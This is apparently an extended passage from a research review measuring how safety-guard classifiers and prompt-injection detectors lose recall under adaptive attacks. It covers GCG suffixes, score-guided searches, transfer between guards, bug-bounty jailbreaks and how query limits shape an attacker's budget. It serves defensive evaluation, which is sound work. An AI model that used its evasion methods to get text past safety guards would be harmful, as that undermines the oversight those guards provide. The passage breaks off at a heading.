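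Earlier explanations of adversarial suffixes focused on chat models and attributed the suffixes' success mainly to attention. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) studied GCG suffixes mainly on Gemma2-2B, with checks on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. Its causal evidence that the attacks depend on attention from the suffix comes from blocking that attention and from patching. Its claim that suffixes which dominate attention more also work on a wider range of requests is based on a correlation of about 0.55.

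*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* also intervened on attention in several chat models. Attention sinks are tokens that receive a disproportionate share of attention from later tokens, and suffix tokens are prone to becoming sinks. Strengthening their influence raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it cut success by up to 84%. The study links the effect to a "refusal direction", a pattern in the model's activations associated with refusing. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) had already found that one suffix strongly suppressed this pattern in Qwen 1.8B Chat across 128 harmful instructions. It compared the suffix with random suffixes of the same length to control for the effect of adding text.

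The two accounts are compatible. Attention from the suffix matters in both, but the study of guards also finds an earlier step in the MLPs. *Attention Hijackers* leaves open what part MLPs play in attacks on chat models. We should expect some difference because the models process text differently. A chat model processes text from left to right, so a suffix can affect only what comes after it, whereas in a BERT-style encoder the suffix can affect the representation of the request before it. The objectives also differ, since an attack on a chat model has to suppress refusal and start a compliant answer, while an attack on a guard has to change a single score. A finding about the refusal direction in a chat model therefore can't be assumed to hold for a guard.

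Studies that only record which features change under attack deserve more caution. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) took four successful attacks on a chat model and switched off the three features that each attack activated most strongly. The model still produced harmful content in all four cases. The features may have been by-products of the attack, or other features may have compensated for their loss. The same doubt applies to the shifts reported in *From Stories to Features*.

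### How far the score has to fall

With a threshold of 0.5, a guard lets through a text with an unsafe probability of 0.49 just as it does one with 0.01. The attacker only needs to push the score below the threshold. If an attack lowered the unsafe probability of every text in a test set from 0.98 to 0.49, recall would be zero, even though the average score would still look moderately high.

To find how far the margin has to fall, convert the threshold t into a margin by reversing the formula for P:

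c = ln(t / (1 − t))

A text with m = 4 has an unsafe probability of 0.98. At a threshold of 0.5, c is 0, so the search must lower m by more than 4. At a threshold of 0.1, c is ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, so the search must lower m by more than about 6.2. Lowering the threshold therefore makes evasion harder, but the guard then also flags every safe text that scores between the new threshold and the old one.

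The table shows the trade-off for an imaginary guard whose margins on safe texts follow a normal distribution with a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 2:

| Threshold | Equivalent margin | Fall needed from m = 4 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4.0 | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | −2.2 | 6.2 | 8.1% |
| 0.01 | −4.6 | 8.6 | 42% |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.1 forces the attacker to gain another 2.2 units of margin, but it also multiplies false alarms by 13. The operator could not make that change under a 1% limit on false positives. For the BERT-based guard in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, lowering the cut-off by 1.8 units of margin raised the implied false-positive rate roughly tenfold.

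Whether 2.2 extra units would stop an attacker depends on the guard and the budget. If a search could lower every text's margin by the same amount D, recall under attack would equal clean recall with the cut-off raised from c to c + D. At a threshold of 0.5 and D = 6, only texts with a clean unsafe probability of at least 0.9975 would stay flagged. In practice the fall varies from text to text, so evaluators have to measure it. Clean recall at the default threshold is a poor guide to recall under attack, because two guards that both flag 95% of unsafe texts can differ greatly in how many they flag by a wide margin.

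### Why a high AUROC does not protect individual texts

AUROC measures how well a guard ranks unsafe texts above safe ones, but an attacker works on one text at a time and only needs to get it below the threshold. Suppose every safe text has m = −4 and every unsafe text has m = 4. The AUROC is 1, and at a threshold of 0.5 the guard makes no mistakes. If an attack then lowers the margin of each unsafe text by 4.5, to −0.5, the guard misses all of them and recall falls to zero. The AUROC is still 1, even when computed on the attacked texts, because every unsafe text still scores above every safe one.

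In this example, the operator could recover by lowering the threshold to 0.1, without adding false positives. But an attacker who can adapt to the new threshold would continue the search. If the search brought the unsafe texts below −4, the AUROC on the attacked set would drop to 0, and any threshold low enough to catch an unsafe text would also flag every safe one.

AUROC on a clean test set doesn't measure how a guard's scores change when someone edits a text. Two guards could give identical scores to every text in the set, and so have the same AUROC, even if one extra token lowers the first guard's margin by 5 and the second's by 0.1. Adding a few attacked texts to the set hardly helps, because AUROC is an average over the unsafe texts. If one in 1,000 unsafe texts carries a guard-targeted suffix and the guard ranks all of those below every safe text, the AUROC falls by at most 0.001.

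Even a small shift in a guard's inputs may sharply reduce a high AUROC. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues studied safety classifiers that work on another model's embeddings, the lists of numbers with which it represents a text. They perturbed those embeddings to simulate changes in the underlying model. A shift of about one degree in direction cut the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance. This was a test of drift, not of an attack, and an attacker who controls only the text can't move the embedding freely in any direction. But the classifiers' confidence gave little sign of the failure, because it fell by only 14% on average and 72% of their errors came with high confidence.

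## How far recall falls in experiments

To measure the fall in recall, an evaluator has to test the same classifier twice at the same threshold, once with attacks made without using its output and once with attacks found by a search that uses it. Several studies have done this, but averaging their results would make little sense because they use different classifiers, requests, search budgets and definitions of success. Some count every text that gets past the classifier, while others count only attacks that also succeed against the model behind it.

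### Chat models as guards in 2024

In a 2024 study, Brown and colleagues used ordinary chat models as guards. Most of the results below are for two of them, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2. Both date from 2023 and neither was built as a safety classifier, so the figures are now mostly of historical interest. But the study measured recall separately for attacks on the chat model alone and attacks that also targeted the guard, and the difference was very large.

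The test set was 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection. The guards gave their verdicts in words, so there was no threshold to adjust. Brown and colleagues report F1 scores, but every text in this test was harmful, so precision is 100% and recall follows directly:

recall = F1 / (2 − F1)

Vicuna and Llama 2 still flagged all 100 requests when the requests carried a suffix tuned only on a chat model. The purpose-built classifiers did worse. Llama Guard 2 went from 98 flagged requests to between 89 and 92, depending on which chat model the suffix was tuned on. Microsoft's moderation service went from 72 to 3. Odd text alone doesn't explain that drop, because the service flagged 78 requests when they carried the unoptimised string from which the search starts. OpenAI's service flagged only 10 of the requests without a suffix, so its recall could not fall much further.

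Brown and colleagues then ran searches that also targeted the guard. They used GCG and spent about four hours on each suffix. They tuned each suffix on a separate set of 100 requests and then attached the same one to every test request. The table shows recall when the guard read only the prompt:

| How the search tuned the suffix | Llama 2 as guard | Vicuna as guard |
|---|---|---|
| On the chat model only | 100% | 100% |
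| Half on the chat model, half on the guard | 37% | 5% |
| On the two in turn | 17% | 46% |
| On a weighted sum of both losses | 0% | 31% |

No method was the strongest against both guards. An evaluator who ran only the weighted sum would have measured Vicuna's recall at 31%, but another search using the same tools lowered it to 5%. Recall fell less when the guards also read the chat model's response. Against the weighted sum, it was then 77% for Llama 2 and 76% for Vicuna.

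The study gives no confidence intervals. With 100 requests, a 95% interval around 31% runs from 23% to 41%, but this accounts only for chance in which requests were sampled. Results also vary with the suffix the search finds. Three suffixes that Brown and colleagues assembled in the same way left Llama 2's recall, with the response included, at 50%, 61% and 77%. They describe their attacks as baselines rather than the strongest possible, so even the low figures may overstate the guards' recall against stronger attacks.

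### Detectors for prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a document or message that an AI agent will read, hoping that the agent will follow them. Several companies sell or give away classifiers meant to catch such text before the agent reads it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences, including four of these classifiers. Three of the four, Protect AI's detector, PIGuard and Meta's PromptGuard, are small BERT-type models, and the fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary.

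The test used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent handles messages, bookings and files. The fixed attack was a template that comes with the benchmark. In the search, a language model repeatedly rewrote the planted text, with up to 800 queries per scenario, and received the detector's confidence score and verdict after each attempt. This gave the attacker scores but no gradients. The table shows how often the agent carried out the attacker's task, for two of the four agents in the study:

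| Detector | Gemini 2.5 Pro, template | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, template | GPT-5 Mini, search | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |

These success rates are for the whole attack, so they set only an upper limit on recall. An attack succeeds only if the detector lets the text through and the agent then follows it, so recall under the search can't be higher than 100% minus the success rate. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, recall is therefore at most 6% for PromptGuard, 10% for Model Armor and Protect AI, and 29% for PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the success rates. With 80 scenarios, the interval for the 71% success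 rate against PIGuard is about 61% to 80%.

When GPT-5 Mini was the agent, the template attack failed every time with each detector, but it also failed every time without one. The rows without a detector are therefore essential, because readers who saw only the results for the defended system would have attributed the agent's own resistance to the detector.

The template succeeded 26% of the time with PromptGuard and 30% without it. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, it succeeded 35% of the time in both cases. Even before anyone adapted to it, PromptGuard was therefore letting through almost all the injections that would have succeeded without it, so its result does not really show recall collapsing under a search. The high recall on Meta's model card was measured on a different set of texts.

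PIGuard appears to have stopped the template attack completely, but the search attack succeeded in 71% of scenarios. PIGuard still made the search harder. Without a detector, the success rate was 100%, and the median number of queries before a first success was 13, compared with 46 with PIGuard. But much of that resistance may come from flagging too much, as the agent completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with PIGuard and 74% without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors' small advantages would remain after tuning to an acceptable false-positive rate.

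Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants, who together did better than the search. On 29 scenarios that both methods attempted, covering detectors and other defences, the search succeeded in 69% and at least one participant succeeded in every one. The comparison favours the participants because many people made independent attempts, but it shows that a scenario the search failed to break was not necessarily safe.

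### A guard retrained against known attacks

In the most recent and most informative experiment, reported in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, Kanwat (2026) retrained Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter guard that Mistral AI released in August 2026, against a known family of attacks. Kanwat found that the retrained guard resisted new attacks from the same family, and then searched for attacks against the retrained version. The attacks leave the harmful request unaltered in the prompt and add text that leads the guard to grade something else.

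Kanwat took 75 requests that the original Shieldstral scored above 0.9 and attached the same addition to each. All 75 then scored below the threshold of 0.5, and the median unsafe probability dropped from 0.986 to 0.016. The median margin fell from about 4.3 to −4.1, roughly twice the fall needed to cross the threshold. A stricter threshold would have helped little, since 84% of the requests would still have got through at 0.1.

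Kanwat's retraining used the original guard as a teacher. For each training text, the teacher scored the whole text and each of its parts separately, and the new guard learned to give the whole text the highest of those scores:

target = max(score of the whole text, score of each part)

Harmless additions should then no longer lower the score of a harmful request. Kanwat trained the new guard on 5,000 harmful and harmless items, each included once clean and twice with additions, plus 1,250 harmless texts that superficially resembled attacks. One version also surrounded the untrusted text with reserved markers that nothing in that text could imitate.

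Retraining did not improve ordinary detection, as expected given that the original guard was the teacher. On 1,500 clean test texts, 801 of them harmful, the original guard had a recall of 47.1% and a false-positive rate of 5.9%. Two training runs of the new guard gave recall of 46.4% and 46.7%, with false-positive rates of 5.2% and 5.3%. More than half of the harmful texts therefore got through without any attack, and the bypass rates below exclude those texts.

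For the first robustness test, Kanwat kept whole branches of the attack collection out of the new guard's training, along with half of the sentences used to fill in the attacks. These held-out attacks got past the original guard 75.0% of the time and the new one 0.8% or 1.6% of the time, depending on the training run. This test is much stricter than reusing the training attacks, and the result would count as a success by most standards of evidence.

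Kanwat then took 50 items that the guard flagged when clean and ran three further attacks on them. The first tried 684 variants on each item without using the guard's score to guide them. The second used the score to decide what to try next, with up to 300 guard calls per item. The third, GCG, used gradients to tune 20 tokens for up to 250 steps, but Kanwat ran it on only 20 of the 50 items.

The next table converts the bypass rates to recall. The conversion combines different samples, since clean recall comes from the 1,500 clean texts and the attack results come from other sets of flagged items. The recall intervals reflect only the uncertainty in the attack results. Clean recall is also uncertain, by about 3.5 percentage points either way.

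| Attack on the retrained guard | Share of flagged texts that got through | Implied recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46–47% |
| Held-out attacks, averaged over attempts | 0.8–1.6% | 46% |
| Any of 684 unguided variants | 4 of 50 (3–19%) | 43% (38–45%) |
| Search guided by the score | 47 of 50 (84–98%) | 3% (1–7%) |
| GCG | 20 of 20 (84–100%) | 0% (0–8%) |
| Any of these last three attacks | 49 of 50 (89–100%) | 1% (0–5%) |

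Differences in scoring seem to explain only a small part of the jump from about 1% to 94%. The held-out test averages over single attempts, while the search counts an item as lost if any attempt succeeds. When Kanwat scored the 684 variants in the same way as the search, they beat only 8% of items, far fewer than if each variant had succeeded independently 1% of the time. Their successes fell on the same few items, so trying more fixed attacks beat few additional ones.

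The guided search made fewer than half as many attempts per item and did far better, but the score accounts for only part of that difference. The search could also draw on 500 ordinary user prompts that the unguided variants did not use, and all of its successes used one of them. Of its 47 successes, 34 also used an arrangement of the added text that appeared in only 162 of the 10,000 attacked training examples and never in the held-out test. Kanwat did not run an experiment to separate the effect of the arrangement from that of the user prompts. A version of the search restricted to plain, harmless text still got 26 of the 50 items past the classifier.

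So the held-out attacks were new in the respects Kanwat had thought to vary, but the search found weaknesses in other respects. A held-out test is poorly suited to catching this kind of failure, because its designer has to decide in advance what counts as new.

The figure of 49 out of 50 may also understate the problem. GCG succeeded on every item it was run on, so the one item that never got through must be among the 30 on which Kanwat did not run it. The guided search got 34 of 50 items through the version with reserved markers (54–79%), which implies recall of about 15%. But Kanwat did not run GCG on that version, so 15% is an upper limit on its recall against the same three attacks. The comparison also rests on a single training run of each version.

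Before the test runs, Kanwat registered a prediction that the unguided variants would evade detection on no more than 20% of items on the version with markers, and the result was 8%. Kanwat added the score-guided search only after seeing a first round of test results. If the study had stopped at the unguided variants, the reported recall under attack would have been around 43%.

### Detectors that read the chat model's own signals

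Some researchers hope to avoid the weaknesses of text classifiers by using how the chat model itself reacts to a prompt. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) do this in *The Model's Tell* for prompts that try to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. They append a fixed sentence announcing that the model will reveal its instructions, record the probability the model assigns to each word of that sentence, and feed those probabilities to a tiny classifier.

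The detector, trained on one public collection of attacks and tested on another, caught 96.3% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate with Llama 3.1 8B as the chat model. Under the same conditions, PIGuard caught 66.7% and Meta's 86-million-parameter Prompt Guard 2 caught 33.3%. Fine-tuning those two on the first collection raised their recall to 87.2% and 85.4% respectively, which means that much of the gap came from a lack of training on the task.

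All of these results are non-adaptive. The attacks in the second collection were written to extract hidden instructions, and nobody tuned them on the detectors' scores. Zhang and colleagues treat a white-box GCG search against their classifier's output as a separate stress test, and the 96.3% does not measure recall under that search.

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, train a detector without any unsafe examples. They do this because supervised classifiers learn from a fixed set of unsafe texts, while attacks keep changing. The detector groups safe prompts by the features they activate inside the chat model, then scores a new prompt by its distance from the nearest group. On five chat models with 8 billion or more parameters, one version of the detector had AUROCs between 0.856 and 0.937. A simple classifier trained with unsafe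 examples had AUROCs between 0.972 and 0.993 on the same models.

A detector of this kind can't overfit to known attacks, which is an advantage when attacks change for reasons unrelated to the detector. It's less clear that this helps against someone searching for attacks it misses. The detector's score depends on the prompt, so an attacker with access to the score could look for additions that make a harmful request resemble ordinary text. The AUROCs don't measure how hard that would be.

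### The results side by side

The table lists the experiments that give recall, or at least a limit on it, under a guard-targeted search. It includes the earlier Joint Research Centre result for Llama Guard 3 8B. "Fixed attack" means the chat-model suffix for the 2024 study, the average public jailbreak template for Llama Guard 3, the benchmark's template for the injection detectors, and the held-out attacks for Shieldstral. Shieldstral's threshold was 0.5 throughout, while the 2024 study and the injection tests used the guards' own verdicts.

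| Guard | Items in the search test | Recall under fixed attack | Recall under search, with 95% interval | Access and budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (Brown and colleagues) | 100 | 100% | 0% (0–4%) | Gradients, one suffix for all items, strongest of three methods |
| Vicuna-7B (same study) | 100 | 100% | 5% (2–11%) | Same |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Bassani and Sanchez) | 100 | 90% | 0% (0–4%) | Gradients, four added tokens |
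| PromptGuard with Gemini 2.5 Pro (Nasr and colleagues) | 80 | At most 74% | At most 6% (3–14%) | Scores, 800 queries |
| PIGuard with Gemini 2.5 Pro (same study) | 80 | No attack succeeded | At most 29% (20–39%) | Same |
| Shieldstral, original (Kanwat) | 50 | 12% | 0% (0–3%) | Scores, 300 guard calls |
| Shieldstral, retrained (same study) | 50 | 46% | 1% (0–5%) | Unguided variants, scores, and gradients on 20 items |
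| Shieldstral, retrained with markers (same study) | 50 | 46% | At most 15% (10–22%) | Unguided variants and scores |

Kanwat's intervals are converted from the published ones, and the rest are standard binomial intervals calculated from the sample sizes. For the two injection detectors, the interval describes the uncertainty in the limit, not in recall itself.

The search column is not a fair ranking of the guards. Shieldstral with markers looks better than Llama Guard 3, for example, but it faced a search without gradients. Comparing results within each row is safer. For both 2024 guards, Llama Guard 3 and the retrained Shieldstral, recall under fixed attacks barely indicated how low it would fall under search. It was a better indicator for the original Shieldstral, whose recall under fixed attacks was already only 12%.

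The rows also differ in starting recall. Llama Guard 3 went from flagging 99 of 100 clean requests to flagging none. The retrained Shieldstral lost nearly as large a share of its detections, but its recall fell by only about 45 percentage points because it had started below 50%.

### Whether adversarial training closes the gap

Adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to a guard's training data, is the natural response to these results and works well against fixed attacks. Testing whether it also works against a search requires running the search again on the retrained guard, because the old successful attacks were tuned on the guard before it was retrained.

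Kanwat retrained three guards and tried more than one method, but repeated the search for only some of them:

| Guard and training method | Held-out attacks that got through, before and after | Search run on the retrained guard? |
|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral, score of the most harmful part | 75.0%, then 0.8–1.6% | Yes: 47 of 50 items got through, and GCG beat 20 of 20 |
| Shieldstral, same method plus markers | 75.0%, then 0.9% | Yes: 34 of 50 got through, GCG not run |
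| Shieldstral, ordinary harmful and harmless labels | 85.1%, then 0.9–1.1% | No |
| Llama Guard 3 1B, score of the most harmful part | 82.0%, then 2.5% | No |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, score of the most harmful part | 9.5%, then 0.0% | No |

The last three rows come from a slightly different test that used the same filler sentences in training and evaluation. Every row shows a large improvement or a rate near zero. In the two cases where Kanwat repeated the search, most items still got through.

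The version trained on ordinary labels had the highest clean recall of the guards in the study, at 83.3% to 84.6% compared with 46% to 47% for the others. Its AUROC was also higher, at about 0.92 compared with 0.80. Some of the extra recall came from flagging more inputs overall, including harmless ones, since its false-positive rate was between 12.6% and 14.9%. Kanwat did not keep the individual scores needed to compare the guards at equal false-positive rates.

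This version of Shieldstral also flagged only about 8% of one set of texts that combined harmless and harmful material, whereas the original had flagged all of them. This is probably because its training examples kept the label of the original item after text was added, so it learned to disregard harmful text in the added part. Its recall under a search is unknown, and given what happened to the other version, the good result on held-out attacks is no reason to assume that it would be high.

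Retraining made other guards flag more harmless text too. The share of harmless texts with harmless additions that were flagged rose from 2.4% to 22.5% for Llama Guard 3 1B and from 10.5% to 25.9% for Qwen3Guard 0.6B. Kanwat has no explanation for why these increases were so much larger than Shieldstral's, which was only from 0.2% to 0.7%. A guard that has partly learned to treat the form of an attack as evidence of harm will do well on fixed attacks partly because it recognises their form, rather than the harm in them.

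Nasr and colleagues found a similar pattern in chat models that developers had trained to resist attacks. AgentDojo's fixed attacks reportedly succeeded against one of these models, MetaSecAlign, 2% of the time, while their search succeeded 96% of the time. They also used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against Circuit Breakers, which aims to stop chat models from producing harmful content, and the attacker succeeded on every request. These are not guards, so the success rates can't be applied to guards, but in both cases the training had not prepared the model for an attacker who adapted to it.

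Adversarial training may still help against a search. The retrained Shieldstral with markers kept 16 of 50 items flagged against the guided search, while the original kept none. In a stronger form of the method, developers optimise new attacks against the model throughout training. Nasr and colleagues argue that in image classification, only this form gave meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack included in training.

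Kanwat sampled the training attacks in advance, so the experiment tests training on a fixed collection, not the stronger method. The stronger method would need much more computation. Searching with 300 guard calls for each of the 10,000 attacked examples would take up to 3 million calls per pass through the data, whereas Kanwat's training runs took about 17 minutes on one graphics card. A company that develops guards could probably afford the extra computation, but a guard trained against one search could remain vulnerable to another.

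## Whether the result applies to guards an attacker cannot inspect

Most of the sharp falls in recall came from searches that used the guard's score or its weights. Customers of a hosted service usually have neither and see only whether the service answers or refuses their prompt. An operator could fairly object that recall measured with full access is too pessimistic for such a guard, because it counts texts that would get through but that no customer would ever find.

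Bassani and Sanchez defeated Llama Guard 3 8B on all 100 unsafe prompts with four added tokens, which shows that texts the guard misses exist very close to each prompt. The objection is right that this doesn't show whether someone without the weights could find one. That person can still tune an attack on a different model and hope it carries over, learn from the service's refusals, or discover that the service runs a guard anyone can download.

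### Attacks built on a different model

The most direct test of transfer between guards is in Leong (2026), *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. Leong used GCG to tune 20-token suffixes against a small DeBERTa encoder fine-tuned as a guard, then tested Llama Guard 3 on 50 suffixes that had flipped the encoder's verdict to safe. None pushed Llama Guard 3 below its threshold, which is compatible with a true transfer rate of up to 7.1%. Some lowered its unsafe probability, for example from about 0.99 to 0.81.

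That example looks less reassuring when the scores are converted to margins. A probability of 0.99 is a margin of 4.6 and 0.81 is a margin of about 1.5, so a suffix tuned on an unrelated guard moved the text roughly two-thirds of the way to a threshold of 0.5. The same fall in margin would have taken a text with a clean score of 0.95 down to 0.45, and the guard would have missed it.

The 7.1% limit also assumes that Llama Guard 3 flagged all 50 requests without a suffix, since a suffix can't cause the guard to miss a request it already misses. In a related test, the guard scored all ten of Leong's prompts below 0.5 before any attack, so it may have missed some of the 50. If it flagged only half, the limit would be 13.7%.

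Clean misses matter even more in Leong's test of transfer within one family of guards, which ran ten attacked prompts through four versions of a larger DeBERTa guard, saved at different points in its training. Of the 40 cases, the guard had flagged the clean prompt in 28, and the suffix pushed the score below 0.5 in two of those. In the other 12, the score started and ended below 0.5, so counting them as transfers would give a misleading rate of 35%. Finished suffixes seldom transferred even between closely related guards, though ten prompts are too few for a reliable rate.

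Leong also had 20 hosted language models rate 49 harmful prompts with and without suffixes tuned on DeBERTa. On average, the suffixes made almost no difference to the ratings. But in 59 of the 980 cases (6%), the rating fell from 0.5 or above to below 0.5, usually by a wide margin, and for one prompt this happened with eight of the 20 models. Each prompt was tested with only one suffix, whereas an attacker could try many.

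Transfer can also work far better than this. Brown and colleagues got nearly every request past Microsoft's moderation service with a suffix tuned only on a chat model. A low transfer rate between one pair of models is therefore weak evidence about transfer between another pair.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* provides a second reason for caution. Its readable examples transferred from small guards to NemoGuard monitors about ten times larger. The abstract gives no success rate, so this result shows that such transfer happens but not how often.

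The two findings are compatible because the researchers transferred different things between guards. Leong reused exact token strings, which may depend on details of the guard they were tuned on, including how it splits up text. Random 20-token sequences from DeBERTa became about 35 tokens in Llama Guard's vocabulary, and Leong suggests, but did not test, that this hinders transfer. The ICML researchers worked out what the small guards were getting wrong and expressed it in readable text, which is less tied to one vocabulary. The size gap between their guards was also smaller than Leong's, where Llama Guard 3 has about 90 times as many parameters as DeBERTa.

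A weakness that transfers between guards is more worrying for an operator than a single attack string that does. Guards trained on the same public data could share a shortcut, such as the link between refusal language and safe labels that Feng and colleagues traced to WildGuardMix. An attacker could study that shortcut in a public guard, so keeping another guard's weights private would not hide it.

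### Learning from the service's answers

An attacker who can query the guard doesn't have to rely on transfer, but querying doesn't guarantee success. Leong had a language model reword 30 harmful prompts up to 20 times each, with DeBERTa's score as feedback. Only one prompt scored below 0.5, at 0.47. GCG, which used DeBERTa's gradients, succeeded on 47 of 100 prompts.

Kanwat's score-guided search, by contrast, used no gradients and still beat the retrained Shieldstral on nearly every item. The two studies tested different guards, but Kanwat's search also allowed far more attempts per item and drew on a much wider range of added text. Leong planned 100 prompts with 100 rewordings each and ran about 6% of that. The result is good evidence that the guard Leong tested resists a short run of paraphrases, but little evidence of how it would fare against a longer or more varied search.

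Coarse scores also slow an attacker's search. Leong ran a token-substitution search against GPT-4o-mini, which rated each prompt between 0 and 1. None of the ten runs brought the rating below 0.5 in 500 steps, and in nine of them all the improvement came within the first 50. When ratings change only in large increments, most small edits to a prompt leave its rating unchanged, so the attacker gets little sign of progress. But ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 31%, and Leong had chosen prompts with high starting scores.

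A verdict alone gives an attacker even less information. But it is enough to let the attacker choose among ready-made texts, as tests of public jailbreak templates on Llama Guard 3 8B showed.

### Public guards inside closed services

A closed service can use a public guard. Download counts don't show how many products run an open guard unchanged, but the objection that attackers lack access doesn't apply to those that do, because an attacker can search for text that evades the guard on a private copy and send the service only the finished text.

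Attackers first have to work out which public guard the service uses. If they guess wrong, their attack works only if it transfers to the actual guard. They face a similar problem if the operator fine-tunes the public guard. Leong's 2 flips in 28 suggest that many ready-made suffixes would then stop working, but Kanwat's retraining experiment suggests that a fresh search may still succeed. Changing only the threshold protects less, because attackers can keep searching until the score is far below any threshold the operator could plausibly set.

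### Anthropic's tests of its hosted classifiers

The most extensive evidence on guards that attackers cannot inspect comes from Anthropic, which paid people to attack its own guards. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a bug-bounty programme for a prototype that checked both prompts and responses. They invited 405 people and estimate that 183 actively took part, spending about 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417).

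The testers were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would reliably get the chat model to answer questions across a whole dangerous domain. The test was ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with a reward of up to $15,000. Under the protocol, the testers had a description of the system's architecture and access to the running system, but not the classifiers' weights or scores. For most of the programme, they could submit an attack, learn which answers had passed the grading, and try again.

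None of the 113 reports showed a guarded model answering all ten questions in even half the detail an unguarded model gives. One seemed to at first, but it relied on a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged the response. An attacker can exploit such a bug without lowering the classifier's score.

This is a good result, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for anyone to deploy it. Sharma and colleagues report that a later version, with different classifiers and a narrower focus on chemical weapons, refused only an extra 0.38% of traffic and needed 23.7% more computation. That version blocked over 95% of a held-out collection of jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the chat model alone. The collection included attacks designed to get past classifiers, but it was a fixed set, and the bounty testers never attacked this version.

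A universal jailbreak is also much harder to achieve than a single missed text. Four reports contained an answer to the hardest question at half detail, and more than 30 contained one to the easiest, although Sharma and colleagues think many of these exploited the grading with long or loosely related answers. In a sample of the testers' prompts, 14% succeeded against the chat model without classifiers and 0.5% with both classifiers running, so the classifiers stopped about 96% of the successes. But an attacker needs only one success, and this figure is an average over attempts, many of which were presumably failed steps in someone's search.

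Later testing found universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* mentions one from a bug bounty, possibly in a later round than the 113 reports. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report four that worked against a last-generation system and took an average of 27 hours to find. They then tested three replacements. One uses an exchange classifier, which judges the response together with the prompt. Another adds a first stage that uses little compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The third, the production system, uses a probe on the chat model's activations as its first stage.

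The tests used eight questions. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets more than five of them answered with half the detail an unguarded model would give, and a universal jailbreak gets all eight answered.

| System | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
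| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | None in the programme, some by outside experts | 0.036% |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | None | 0.050% |

Nearly all live traffic is presumably harmless, so the false-positive rate can't be much higher than the rate in the last column. This is far lower than the 2025 prototype's 44%.

There is weaker evidence that the production system is harder to break. At the last-generation rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Chance could therefore explain the difference, even before allowing for changes in the questions, the payments and the chat model. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, and the one vulnerability they found took 30 hours to find.

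The two-stage system gives reason for caution about relying on such programmes. No attack in the programme got all eight questions answered, but experts outside it found universal jailbreaks, though Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. An earlier conference abstract for *Constitutional Classifiers++* presents the two-stage system as the production-grade one and reports only the programme's result. The abstract's refusal rate of 0.036% is also for the two-stage system, and the later production system refused 0.05%.

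Anthropic has since revised its guards again. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported on 1 July that a new classifier for Claude Fable 5 blocks the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls "in over 99% of cases". That figure is for a known technique, and it can't be read as recall against adaptive attackers, because Kanwat's retrained guard stopped held-out attacks about as reliably and then failed against a search for attacks that evade it.

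### How limits on use change the attacker's budget

Hiding scores, limiting queries and suspending accounts do not change the guard's decision rule. A text that gets past the guard does so regardless of who sends it and what they could see while writing it. These measures affect how likely an attacker is to find such a text.

In the earlier example, where each candidate had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 300 attempts gave the attacker about a 95% chance of success. With 10 attempts, the chance is only 9.6%. A limit of 10 is therefore effective against one person with one account, but someone with 30 accounts has 300 attempts again. Hiding the score makes each attempt less informative, so the attacker needs more of them.

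In Anthropic's tests, finding each high-risk vulnerability in the last-generation system took about 53,000 queries. At 100 queries a day per account, that would take one account about 530 days, or 50 accounts about 11 days. Suspending accounts for flagged prompts makes the search harder. If each account were suspended after five flags, a search that triggered 300 would use up 60 accounts.

Attackers differ more in skill than these averages suggest, and they can share a strategy that works. Finding a universal jailbreak may take tens of thousands of queries, but the next person needs only a few to use it. Limits on each account slow the search for a jailbreak much more than they stop others from using it.

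Suspending accounts also requires a very low false-positive rate. If a service suspends accounts after five flags, and its guard wrongly flags 0.05% of safe prompts independently, an honest customer who sends 1,000 prompts has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of suspension. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the chance is 97%. False flags are unlikely to be independent in practice. Sharma and colleagues found that over-refusals rose more on chemistry questions, so a chemistry student would run a higher risk than a calculation from the average rate would give.

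### What access to assume

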